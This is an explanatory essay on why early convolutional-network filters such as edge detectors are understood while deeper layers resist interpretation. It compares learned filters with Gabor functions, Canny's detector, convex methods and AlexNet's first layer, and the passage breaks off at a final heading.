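# Learned edge detectors and filters in deep networks: what is understood, and why the rest is hard to interpret

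## Filters, gradient descent and what it means to know a network's algorithm

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through a stack of layers to produce an answer, such as the name of the object in the image. Each layer slides filters, which are small arrays of numbers, over the output of the previous layer. A training procedure sets these numbers by starting from random values and adjusting them over many labelled photographs until the network's answers are mostly right. Such networks became the dominant approach to computer vision in the 2010s. The layer nearest the image is fairly easy to interpret because it consists largely of detectors for edges and colour contrasts. The later layers are much harder to interpret, and researchers can print every number in a network and still be unable to explain how it distinguishes cats from dogs.

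Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work on this gap. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field's aim as identifying the features, circuits and learned algorithms that produce a trained network's behaviour. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network represents, such as an edge at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that carries out a computation someone can describe.

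### Convolution on a small grid

Take a greyscale image as a grid of pixel values X, where a larger number means a brighter pixel, and a filter K with three rows and three columns of weights. Convolution lays the filter over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. Then the filter moves one pixel along and the same thing happens again. The output at row i and column j is

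```
Z[i,j] = Σ(k=1..3) Σ(l=1..3)  X[i+k−1, j+l−1] · K[k,l]
```

The textbook chapter *Convolutional Nets* gives this filter for vertical edges:

```
1   0  −1
1   0  −1
1   0  −1
```

Here is an image to try it on, four rows by six columns, with a bright patch in the upper left:

```
9  9  9  1  1  1
9  9  9  1  1  1
9  9  9  1  1  1
1  1  1  1  1  1
```

The filter fits into this image at eight positions. In the top left corner, the left column of the patch adds up to 27 and so does the right column, and the output is 27 − 27 = 0. One step to the right, the patch straddles the boundary between bright and dark, and the output is 27 − 3 = 24. All eight outputs are

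```
0  24  24  0
0  16  16  0
```

The second row has 16 where the first has 24 because the patch there includes the dark bottom row, so the left column adds up to only 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The bottom left patch contains a strong horizontal edge, but the output is 0 because the left and right columns both add up to 19. The filter measures only how much brighter the left side of a patch is than the right. The filter's transpose, with ones along the top and minus ones along the bottom, gives 24 at that same position.

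### From one filter to a stack of layers

Two more steps turn a filter into a neuron. The network adds a constant, the bias b, and then replaces any negative result with zero. Engineers call the second step a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

```
Y[i,j] = max(0, Z[i,j] + b)
```

With b = −10, the outputs above become 14 and 6 along the vertical edge and 0 elsewhere. The bias acts as a threshold, so a faint edge that scores 8 would now give 0. An edge with the dark side on the left scores −24 before the bias and also gives 0, so detecting both kinds of edge takes a second neuron. In a convolutional network, "neuron" means one filter with its bias and its ReLU, applied at every position. The grid of numbers it produces is one channel of the layer's output.

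A colour image already has three channels, for red, green and blue, and a filter over it has a 3×3 slice for each, which makes 27 weights. *Convolutional Nets* builds a detector for vertical red edges by putting the edge filter in the red slice and zeros in the other two. Further in, the sum runs over every channel c of the layer below:

```
Y[i,j,m] = max(0, b[m] + Σ(c) Σ(k) Σ(l)  X[i+k−1, j+l−1, c] · K[k,l,c,m])
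```

where m numbers the neurons of the current layer. If the layer below has 64 channels, one 3×3 neuron has 576 weights, and this is where reading them gets difficult. A weight on the red channel means something straight away. A weight of 0.3 on channel 17 means nothing until someone has worked out what channel 17 responds to. Chris Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, when he worked at OpenAI, gives this as the reason why researchers often look at first-layer weights and rarely at the others. He compares the task to reading program code in which every variable has lost its name.

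The ReLU also makes deep networks harder to interpret. Which neurons contribute to the output depends on the image, so no single template describes a neuron deep in the network. Without the ReLU, two convolutions in a row would be equivalent to one larger convolution, and the whole stack would reduce to a single set of templates that could be displayed as pictures.

A neuron's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect its output at one position, also grows with depth. In a stack of 3×3 filters, the receptive field is 3×3 pixels in the first layer, 5×5 in the second and 7×7 in the third. Many networks make it grow faster with pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each 2×2 block of a channel. A 3×3 filter placed after one such convolution and one pooling step has a receptive field of 8×8. Pooling also discards some information about where in the block an edge was.

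### Spatial frequency and the Gabor function

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. Fine texture has a high spatial frequency and smooth shading has a low one. For regular stripes, it is one divided by the wavelength, the distance from one bright stripe to the next. The edge filter above responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others. On vertical stripes with a wavelength of four pixels (columns of 9, 9, 1, 1 and so on), its output swings between 24 and −24. On the finest stripes a pixel grid can hold, with columns alternating 9, 1, 9, 1, the left and right columns of every patch are equal, so the output is 0 everywhere.

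A Gabor function describes filters of this sort in general. It is a wave under a bell-shaped window:

```
g(x,y) = exp( −(x'² + γ²·y'²) / (2σ²) ) · cos( 2π·x'/λ + ψ )

x' =  x·cos θ + y·sin θ
y' = −x·sin θ + y·cos θ
```

The wavelength λ sets the width of the stripes, and so the spatial frequency to which the filter responds best. The angle θ rotates the whole pattern. The phase ψ shifts the wave within the window. At ψ = 0, the filter has a bright bar in the middle with dark bars on either side and responds to lines, while at ψ = 90° it has a bright half and a dark half and responds to edges. The window's width σ determines how many stripes fit in it. The aspect ratio γ stretches the window, and values below 1 make it longer along the stripes. With λ = 4, θ = 0, ψ = 90° and a window wide enough to be practically flat, the formula reproduces the 3×3 edge filter.

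So five numbers fix every weight of a Gabor filter, however large the filter is. Engineers chose these numbers by hand long before training became the usual way to get filters, and they occasionally still do. For example, *Combinational neural network using Gabor filters for the classification of handwritten digits* (2017) combined three wavelengths, three window widths and eight angles into a bank of 72 filters. Filters of much the same form fill the first layers of trained image classifiers from AlexNet (2012) onwards, although nobody designed those by hand.

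Animals have something similar. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, described 303 cells in the cortex of cats and classed 233 as "simple". A simple cell has regions where light excites it and regions where light inhibits it, side by side with straight boundaries. In cells that preferred a narrow slit of light, turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, says the Gabor function is the most common mathematical model of these cells, but argues for a rival model with a firmer theoretical basis.

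### Gradient descent

Training needs a single number for how bad the network's answers are, the loss L. For a classifier, the usual loss on one photograph is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0 when p = 1 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. Gradient descent then changes every weight w in the network by the same rule:

```
w  ←  w − η · ∂L/∂w
```

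The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose a little, and the learning rate η is a small constant. If the derivative is 0.5 and η is 0.01, the update lowers the weight by 0.005. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the derivatives in one pass from the output back to the first layer. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so the derivative for each weight is a sum of contributions from the whole image. Training repeats the update many thousands of times, using a small random batch of photographs each time.

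The loss depends only on the final output and the label, so it doesn't directly reward a network for detecting edges or for giving each neuron one clear job. If we double a ReLU neuron's weights and bias and halve the weights that read from it, the network gives the same answers at the same loss. Swapping channels 5 and 17, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves both unchanged. Designers often add a small penalty on large weights, which does affect the first example, but it doesn't directly favour parts that people can understand. Any order inside a trained network arises indirectly, because it helped predict the labels or because the architecture and the training procedure favoured it.

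### Three levels of description

Much of the discussion about what it takes to know how such a network works borrows its terms from the vision scientist David Marr. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) distinguished four levels at which one can describe an information-processing system, and the version that lasted has three. The top level is what the system computes and why, the middle level is the representation and algorithm it uses, and the bottom level is the hardware that runs the algorithm. Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition, which is the right operation for a shop partly because the total should not depend on the order of the items. Its algorithm might be to write numbers in decimal, add the last digits first and carry. Its hardware might be gears or transistors, and either could run that algorithm.

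For an image classifier, the top level is a list of categories and a great many labelled examples. This specifies the task less fully than arithmetic specifies addition, because there is no theory of what makes a photograph one of a cat. The bottom level is the weights and the operations on them, which are available in full, like a complete wiring diagram. The middle level, the algorithm, is missing. Someone with the complete wiring diagram of a cash register could simulate it and get every total right without noticing that it carries digits. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, similarly argue that without some interpretation, one can only call the lists of numbers inside a trained network "representations" and the run from input to output "the algorithm". Those labels explain nothing about a particular network because they apply to every network.

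Neural networks may not have a distinct middle level, the algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, raise a stronger doubt by tying understanding to compression. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but no one has found a short set of rules for Go. Networks that classify ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, did not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording argue that much of what a recogniser needs is a large collection of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them. They conclude that the architecture, loss and learning rule are the parts people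 can understand.

The training recipe is worth understanding, but it doesn't explain why a finished network classified a particular photograph as a dog. The middle level of description does exist in at least one kind of case. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with different-looking circuits for the same arithmetic task share a single abstract algorithm. But arithmetic is about as compressible as a task can be, so this result is little evidence about how networks recognize balloons. A plausible guess is that some parts of image classifiers have a short description, as edge filters certainly do, while others are closer to a large collection of separate facts.

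### Four tests of understanding

Researchers have no agreed definition of success in explaining a network. The glossary in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines "circuit" and "intervention", but it describes "mechanistic explanation" only informally, as a symbolic algorithm that people can understand and that explains the model's computation. In practice, researchers make four kinds of check. They describe what a part responds to, predict its response to new inputs, edit it and look for the expected effect, or rebuild it by hand. Here, an algorithm-level account of a network means a description of the steps from input to output that is precise enough for the last three checks.

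The 3×3 edge filter passes all four tests. We can describe it as "brighter on the left than on the right" and predict from its arithmetic that it outputs zero on two-pixel stripes. Flipping the signs of its weights makes it respond to the opposite edges, and anyone can write down the nine weights from the description.

For larger parts of a network, describing what a part responds to is the easiest test to pass, but it is also the most likely to mislead. In Olah's example, a neuron that responds strongly to pictures of dogs' heads might detect heads, but it might instead detect snouts or a texture of fur found only on heads. A network can also contain information without using it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require.

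Prediction is a stricter test than description, because a prediction can turn out wrong. Hubel and Wiesel could usually use a map of a simple cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions to predict, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to a shape they had not yet shown it. For another 70 cells in the same study, which they called "complex", maps made with small spots of light did not allow such predictions. They could still describe what many of those cells preferred, so being able to describe a cell's preference does not guarantee being able to predict its responses from such a map.

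Editing a part of a network tests whether that part affects the network's behavior. The simplest edit is ablation, which removes a part or sets its output to zero. When Olah's team removed a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks from a classifier, the network began to misclassify animals facing right, as their account implied. But an effect alone shows only that the part matters, and Hu and colleagues list ways it can mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The initial disruption apparently occurs because the sudden change upsets circuits downstream. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a missing one, which makes the missing part look less important than it was. A good edit therefore comes with a prediction of what should change, where, and what should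 stay the same.

Rebuilding is the most demanding of the four tests. Lillicrap and Kording's standard for a whole network is that a useful description would let people write a powerful image recogniser directly as code, with no training. Nobody has done that for a photograph classifier. Olah's team did it for part of one, using a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, up to curve detectors. A vague description cannot pass this test because whoever rebuilds the network has to specify every weight. A hand-built part that works proves that the described algorithm is sufficient for the job, but the trained network might still do the job another way. A rebuild is therefore most convincing when the results of predictions and edits on the original network agree with it.

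## Canny's edge detector and why classical methods are easier to understand

A single 3×3 filter turns an image into a grid of numbers, but measuring machine parts requires outlines. In *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, Canny (1986) described a complete method for turning a photograph into thin, connected lines, and programmers still use it. People understand this method at all three of Marr's levels. Canny wrote down what an edge detector should achieve, derived a filter from that and gave the steps for applying it. The hardware hardly matters, and *Fast Path, Exact Path* (2026) describes a version wired into a low-cost programmable chip.

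### From three criteria to one filter

Canny started with a one-dimensional signal in which brightness jumps by A at position x = 0 and the camera adds random noise of strength n₀. A filter f of half-width W slides along this signal, and the detector marks an edge wherever the filter's output has a local maximum. A good detector should miss few real edges and mark few false ones (detection), place its marks close to the true edge (localisation), and mark each edge only once.

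For a step edge, the first two criteria become

```
detection    = (A/n₀) · | ∫(−W..0) f(x) dx |  /  √( ∫(−W..W) f(x)² dx )

localisation = (A/n₀) · | f′(0) |  /  √( ∫(−W..W) f′(x)² dx )
```

The first formula divides the filter's response to the step by its typical response to noise. The second is roughly one divided by the typical distance between the marked edge and the true edge. It is higher for filters with a steeper slope at the centre, because their output has a sharper peak, which noise shifts less.

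Maximising the product of these two criteria gives a "difference of boxes", with the same positive weight for every pixel on one side and the same negative weight for every pixel on the other. This filter works badly on noisy images. Each time it moves, pixels enter and leave the sum at full weight, so the output has many small peaks around a single edge. Canny's third criterion therefore requires the average distance between neighbouring noise peaks in the output, 2π·√(∫f′² / ∫f″²), to be a fixed fraction of the filter's width.

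With this constraint, the calculus of variations gives the general form of the best filter, and a numerical search fills in the remaining parameters. There is also a trade-off between detection and localisation, because stretching a filter to four times its width doubles the detection score but halves the localisation score. The product of the two scores stays the same, so the criteria fix the filter's shape but leave its width to the user.

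The best shape looks much like the derivative of a Gaussian, or bell curve. *Edge Detection*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, has the formula:

```
f(x) = −x / (√(2π)·σ³) · exp( −x² / (2σ²) )
```

Canny used this approximation, the derivative of a Gaussian, in all the experiments, although it isn't optimal. Its product of detection and localisation is 0.92, against 1.12 for the filter it replaces, and it is about 10% worse at avoiding double responses. Canny's table also has a filter with a product of 1.57 that is practically as good as the Gaussian derivative at avoiding double responses. Canny chose the Gaussian derivative because it takes less computation in two dimensions, where one Gaussian blur followed by the slopes in two directions is enough to calculate the slope in every direction. We therefore know both how much performance the filter gives up and why Canny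 accepted the compromise.

### The four steps on a small image

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives the usual modern version of the algorithm in four steps.

The first step is smoothing. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which suppresses noise.

The second step computes the gradient, meaning how steeply brightness changes and in which direction. Most implementations use the Sobel filter:

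```
−1  0  1
−2  0  2
−1  0  1
```

If every row of an image is 0 0 0 10 10 10, the filter's outputs across each row are 0, 40, 40, 0. Where the filter straddles the step, its right column contributes 1·10 + 2·10 + 1·10 = 40 and its left column contributes 0. Where brightness is uniform, the two columns cancel, so the output is 0 whether the area is dark or bright.

The filter's transpose measures the vertical change, and the gradient's magnitude is √(Gx² + Gy²). On the vertical step, Gx = 40 and Gy = 0. If the same step is diagonal, so that the rows of a patch are 0 0 10, then 0 10 10, then 10 10 10, both responses are 30, the magnitude is 42.4 and the direction is 45°. So two filters are enough to measure edges at any angle, with a small error in strength.

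The third step, non-maximum suppression, thins the lines. Suppose the edge is slightly blurred and each row is 0 0 0 5 10 10 10. The Sobel responses are 0, 20, 40, 20, 0, which would give a line three pixels wide. The algorithm compares each pixel with its neighbours along the gradient direction and keeps it only if it is the largest, so just the 40 survives. (For the sharp step, with its two equal 40s, a program needs a rule for ties.)

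The last step uses two thresholds, say 30 and 15. Pixels with strength above 30 are edges, and pixels below 15 are not. A pixel in between counts as an edge only if a chain of pixels above 15 connects it to one above 30. The detector therefore keeps the whole of a contour with strengths 40, 35, 22, 18, 33, but discards an isolated pixel of strength 22. With a single threshold at 30, the same contour would have a gap in the middle.

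### Parts that have a purpose

Each step in Canny's detector has a documented reason, so we can predict the effect of removing it. Without smoothing, speckle produces false edges, and without non-maximum suppression, the lines are thick. With one threshold instead of two, contours break up, and Canny could estimate how much. If the threshold equals the average response along an edge, noise pushes about half of the contour below it.

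Anyone can also test each part of a classical detector separately. Birchfield scaled several derivative filters to respond equally to an ideal step, then applied them to pure noise on a flat grey area. The output of the plain difference filter (−1, 0, 1) had a standard deviation of 20.9, and that of the Sobel filter 13.0, a ratio of 1.61. We can predict this ratio from the weights alone, because the standard deviation of a weighted sum of independent noise is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. After scaling, that root is √2 ≈ 1.41 for the plain difference and √12/4 ≈ 0.87 for Sobel, which gives a predicted ratio of 1.63.

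Canny's detector does about as well as any method in computer vision on the four tests of description, prediction, editing and rebuilding. It had an advantage over a trained network because its description came before the program.

### Convex methods

Learning from data does not by itself make a method obscure. In linear regression, a computer also finds the weights from examples, but we can say exactly which weights it will find. Take two data points, with y = 2 at x = 1 and y = 3 at x = 2, and fit the line y = wx. The squared error is

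```
L(w) = (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)² = 5w² − 16w + 13
```

This is a parabola with its only minimum at w = 1.6, where the loss is 0.2. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to this minimum from any starting point. With many inputs, the solution is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the examples. It is unique as long as no input is a linear combination of the others.

The underlying property is convexity. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum.

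Support vector machines, which were a standard choice for image classification before deep networks, are convex too. For two classes that a flat boundary can separate, with labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, the machine solves

```
minimise ½‖w‖²   subject to   yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1  for every example i
```

A support vector machine chooses the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. Suppose one class has points at 1 and 2 on a line and the other has points at 4 and 7. The boundary falls at 3, halfway between 2 and 4. Deleting the points at 1 and 7 would not move it, because it depends only on the examples at the edge of the margin, called "support vectors". We can look at those examples to see why the boundary is where it is.

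For simple models like these, classical theory offered guarantees about both finding the best fit and performance on new data, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* recounts. But these guarantees give us a weaker understanding than we have of Canny's detector. A linear classifier that recognises cats in 224×224 colour photographs has 150,528 weights. We can use the theory to determine which weights training will produce, but not to explain how those weights relate to cats.

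### What gradient training leaves open

A deep network's designers choose the number of layers and the size of the filters, but nobody specifies what any neuron is for, and no formula gives the weights that training will produce.

One ReLU neuron is enough to show why. We can fit the same two data points with y = v·max(0, u·x), where u is the neuron's weight and v is the weight on its output. For positive u, this is the old line with w = u·v, so any pair with u·v = 1.6 is optimal. For example, (1, 1.6) and (4, 0.4) both have a loss of 0.2. Their midpoint, (2.5, 1), gives w = 2.5 and a loss of 4.25. A convex loss cannot be higher between two minima than at them, so this loss is not convex. The starting point now matters as well. If gradient descent starts at u = −1, the neuron outputs 0 for both examples, both derivatives are zero, and the loss stays at 13.

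The many equally good pairs come from the rescaling that already appeared under gradient descent. Mathematicians call such rescalings, and swaps of neurons, symmetries of the network. Here are both in a network with two hidden neurons, at x = 2:

```
original           3·max(0, 2x − 1)  +  5·max(0, 4 − x)     =  3·3 + 5·2     =  19
neurons swapped    5·max(0, 4 − x)   +  3·max(0, 2x − 1)    =  5·2 + 3·3     =  19
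first rescaled   0.3·max(0, 20x − 10) + 5·max(0, 4 − x)     =  0.3·30 + 5·2  =  19
```

The three also agree at every other x. Swapping only changes the order of a sum. Rescaling works because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) for any positive α, an identity that *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states for general layers. Smoother nonlinearities such as tanh still allow swapping, but they lack this property. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, while a tenth of tanh(10) is 0.10.

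*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts the resulting redundancy. A layer of d ReLU neurons has d free scaling factors and d! possible orders, so 64 neurons can be ordered in about 10^89 ways. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that a whole network has the symmetries of all its parts.

According to *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), a quantity that changes under such a symmetry describes the particular weights, not the function they compute. The first neuron above has an incoming weight of 2 in one version and 20 in another, but the product of its incoming and outgoing weights is 6 in both, so the size of the incoming weight can't be interpreted without the outgoing weight.

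Still, these symmetries are probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of a specification for trained networks. A researcher can rescale every neuron to a standard size, and the neurons' arbitrary order doesn't obscure what each one does. Hand-designed Gabor filters also come in an arbitrary order, and they are easy to understand. When Canny's program marks a false edge, its user can ask which criterion or assumption failed, but a trained network has no list of criteria and assumptions to check.

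### Deep learning theory in 2026

A general theory of training, which doesn't yet exist, might make up for some of this by predicting what a network will learn from its architecture and data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* is optimistic, but it calls present understanding "primitive" and says that practitioners found most training methods by trial and error. Networks also train and generalise better than the classical guarantees can explain. Although every number in a network can be inspected, networks are hard to understand, on this view, because a great many quantities interact nonlinearly and the data are hard to describe simply.

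The paper is optimistic partly because mathematicians can solve simplified networks, such as "deep linear" networks with no ReLU, and partly because simple laws describe overall quantities, such as how the error falls as a network grows. The hope is for a "mechanics" of learning, which would relate to mechanistic interpretability somewhat as physics relates to biology. It would mostly predict coarse statistics of training, so even a successful version might not explain what channel 17 detects.

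Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, surveys the existing theories and lists what each leaves out. Approximation theory shows that a network able to do a task exists, but not that training will find it. Bounds on performance with new data are often too loose to be informative. The strongest results on optimisation tend to apply to extremely wide networks whose features barely change during training. The last limitation matters here because an image classifier's edge filters begin as random numbers and change during training. Zhao lists the transition between the regimes of nearly fixed and changing features, in networks of finite width, as an open problem, and describes the field as "plural rather than unified by a single theorem".

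### Thresholds and larger classical pipelines

Parts of classical methods are also hard to understand. Canny's paper sets the two thresholds from an estimate of the noise in the image, with the high one two to three times the low one. In common implementations, the user picks both. Birchfield shows that on a noisy picture, low thresholds let speckle through, and high ones remove faint detail along with the speckle. The right thresholds depend on the picture and on what the user wants from it, and the three criteria cannot determine them.

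Canny's full detector was also more complicated than the four steps. It ran filters of several widths and six orientations, and checked how well each long filter fitted a straight edge. It then predicted the wide filters' output from that of the narrow ones, and added a new edge only where the prediction was too low. Canny also tried to merge in a separate detector for thin ridges, but the results were inconclusive because there was no clear reason to prefer one type of edge over the other. The rule for combining the parts lacked the clear derivation that each part had.

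Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs's 2005 pedestrian detector divides a 64×128-pixel window into small cells and measures how much edge each cell contains at nine angles. It normalises these measurements over overlapping blocks and passes the resulting 3,780 numbers to a linear support vector machine. Each weight multiplies a measurement that is easy to describe, such as the amount of near-vertical edge in a cell by the left shoulder. But the weights are learned from training examples, and 3,780 of them are too many to serve as a short description of what a pedestrian looks like. The detector is easier to interpret than a deep network mainly because only one of its layers is learned.

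### Learned detectors find human-marked boundaries better

The usual benchmark for edge detection is BSDS500, a set of 500 photographs in which several people marked the boundaries by hand. A predicted edge pixel counts as correct if it pairs up with a human-marked pixel within 0.75% of the image's diagonal, or about four pixels. Precision P is the share of predicted pixels that are correct, recall R is the share of human-marked pixels that the detector finds, and the score is F = 2PR/(P + R). The standard figure, ODS, uses the single threshold that works best over all the images, so the score for Canny's detector already leaves out some of the difficulty of setting thresholds.

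Canny's score depends a good deal on who runs it. *Fast Path, Exact Path* tested the version in OpenCV, a widely used software library. *Rule-Based Spatial Mixture-of-Experts U-Net for Explainable Edge Detection* (2026) and *MEMO* (2026) used Canny as a baseline for their own networks. *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator* (2026) tuned the width of Canny's blur, but on the benchmark's validation images rather than its test images. Among these recent comparisons, the highest standard score for a learned detector is the one *EasyControlEdge* (2026) reports for GED, an older system that adapts an image generator to draw edges.

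| Detector | Kind | ODS | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canny (OpenCV) | designed | 0.508 | *Fast Path, Exact Path* |
| Canny | designed | 0.545 | *Rule-Based Spatial Mixture-of-Experts U-Net for Explainable Edge Detection* |
| Canny | designed | 0.610 | *MEMO* |
| Canny, one tuned blur width | designed | 0.658 (validation images) | *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator* |
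| HED (2015) | learned | 0.788 | *MEMO* |
| SAUGE (2025) | learned | 0.847 | *MEMO* |
| MEMO (2026) | learned | 0.854 | *MEMO* |
| GED (2024) | learned | 0.859 | *EasyControlEdge* |

People's edge markings score about 0.80 against one another. The newest networks score higher, probably because a network can learn which edges annotators tend to agree on, while each person follows their own taste. Even a well-tuned Canny detector scores far below a network from 2015.

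Much of the gap comes from the task. *Rule-Based Spatial Mixture-of-Experts U-Net for Explainable Edge Detection* attributes Canny's low score to its inability to tell texture from structure. Canny's three criteria can't make that distinction because they define an edge as a step in brightness with noise added. A blade of grass in a lawn fits that definition, but the annotators were marking the boundaries of things and mostly ignored the grass. Canny's method is easy to understand partly because he chose a problem simple enough to write down. The networks are better at finding the boundaries that annotators mark, a task that nobody has managed to specify except by examples.

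Learned edge detectors have also relied on one of Canny's steps, non-maximum suppression. Standard scoring applies it, along with thinning, to a network's output before comparing that output with the human markings. According to *MatchED* (2026), without this clean-up HED's score drops from 0.788 to 0.588 and SAUGE's from 0.847 to 0.700, because their raw lines are thick. *MatchED* adds a small network of about 21,000 parameters that learns to draw thin lines, and with it SAUGE reaches 0.854 without the clean-up. A learned network can therefore replace the classical step, but we can't explain it as we can the classical step.

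People don't always choose the edge detector that agrees best with annotators. *Beyond Paired Data* (2025), which locates a drone by matching its camera images to aerial maps, compared several detectors and kept Canny's. A learned alternative was slightly more accurate but much slower, and learned detectors often produced dense edge maps whose extra detail could confuse the matching.

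## The first-layer filters of AlexNet and later image classifiers

Canny derived an edge filter from written criteria. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, set no criteria for what any filter should do, and gradient descent produced edge filters anyway. Their network, AlexNet, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has about 60 million parameters in eight layers. An ensemble of such networks won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the five that the network considers most likely.)

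### The 96 filters

Each of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer is 11 pixels high, 11 pixels wide and three colour channels deep, so it has 363 weights. Together the filters have 34,848 weights, less than 0.1% of the network's total. They move across the image four pixels at a time (a stride of four), and each produces a 55×55 grid of outputs.

After training, some filters were stripes or edges at various angles and spatial frequencies, and others were blobs of colour. The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes the blobs as colour-opponent, meaning that one colour raises the filter's output and a contrasting colour lowers it.

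The network was too big for the memory of one graphics processor, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues split it across two, with 48 first-layer filters on each. Each second-layer neuron received input only from the filters on its own processor. The filters on one processor became mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured. This happened in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although the coloured filters were not always on the same processor. Krizhevsky and his colleagues attributed this difference to the restricted connections.

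### Why this layer can be read directly

Only first-layer weights act on pixels, so only they mean something by themselves. If w is the list of a filter's 363 weights and x is the list of 363 pixel values in a patch, the output before the bias and the ReLU is

```
z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆₃x₃₆₃ = ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos φ
```

where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors and φ is the angle between them. Among all patches with the same ‖x‖, the one that gives the largest output has φ = 0, which means that it is proportional to w. So a picture of the weights is also a picture of the filter's favourite patch. (AlexNet subtracts an average from every pixel before the first layer, so pixel values can be negative, as weights can.)

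The output is also linear in the input, so the response to the sum of two patches is the sum of the two responses. If we know how a filter responds to each of the 363 values separately, we can predict its response to every possible patch.

Neither shortcut works in the second layer, because a ReLU, a normalisation step and pooling come between its weights and the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed a method for projecting the activity of later layers back to pixels.

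### Faults that Zeiler and Fergus found

Zeiler and Fergus trained their own copy of AlexNet and came within 0.1 percentage points of its published error. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low spatial frequencies but little in between. Their pictures of the second layer showed aliasing, which they attributed to the first layer's stride of 4.

Aliasing happens when samples are too far apart to capture a pattern. If an image has stripes with a wavelength of five pixels, a filter with a stride of 4 moves four fifths of a wavelength per step, which gives the same outputs as moving back one fifth. The outputs therefore repeat every five steps, or 20 pixels, and the stripes appear four times as wide as they are. At a stride of 2, the outputs repeat every 2.5 steps, or five pixels, which is correct. A single filter's outputs misrepresent stripes with wavelengths below eight pixels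 at stride 4 and below four pixels at stride 2.

Zeiler and Fergus therefore shrank the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and halved the stride to 2. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer were "dead", and the aliasing in the second layer disappeared. Top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% to 16.5%, and top-1 error, which counts only the network's best guess, fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

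We can't credit the whole improvement to the first layer, because the new network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections in three later layers that AlexNet had split between processors. Still, this is decent evidence that people understood the first layer well enough to put that understanding to use. They looked at the weights, identified a fault with a known cause in signal processing, and applied a remedy that removed the visible symptoms.

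### How well early layers transfer between tasks

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues report in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that these filters had become so familiar that researchers who found anything else in the first layer suspected bad settings or a software bug. They wanted to know how far into a network this generality extends. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on each. Then they copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify images from B.

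A drop in accuracy could mean that the copied layers were specialised for A, or that new layers had trouble working with frozen ones, wherever those came from. As a control, the experimenters froze the first n layers of network B and retrained the rest on B.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly with three layers copied, and more with four to seven. The control also did worse when the network was split in the middle, particularly after layer 4 or 5, even though the task had not changed. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neurons in neighbouring middle layers had adapted to each other in ways that the new layers could not relearn alone. Specialisation became the main cause of the drop only at layers 6 and 7.

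The drop in accuracy also depended on how similar the tasks were. Copying seven layers between random halves of ImageNet lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points. When one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones, accuracy fell by about 25 points. Even then, copied layers did better than layers with random weights.

The first two layers are useful for many tasks, but a classifier that uses only their outputs is not very accurate. Zeiler and Fergus trained a linear support vector machine on the outputs of single layers of their network, using Caltech-101, a set of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. Its accuracy was 44.8% with the first layer's outputs and 86.2% with the fifth's. Most of what makes the categories easy to separate arises after the first layer, where the weights are harder to interpret.

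### How closely Gabor functions fit

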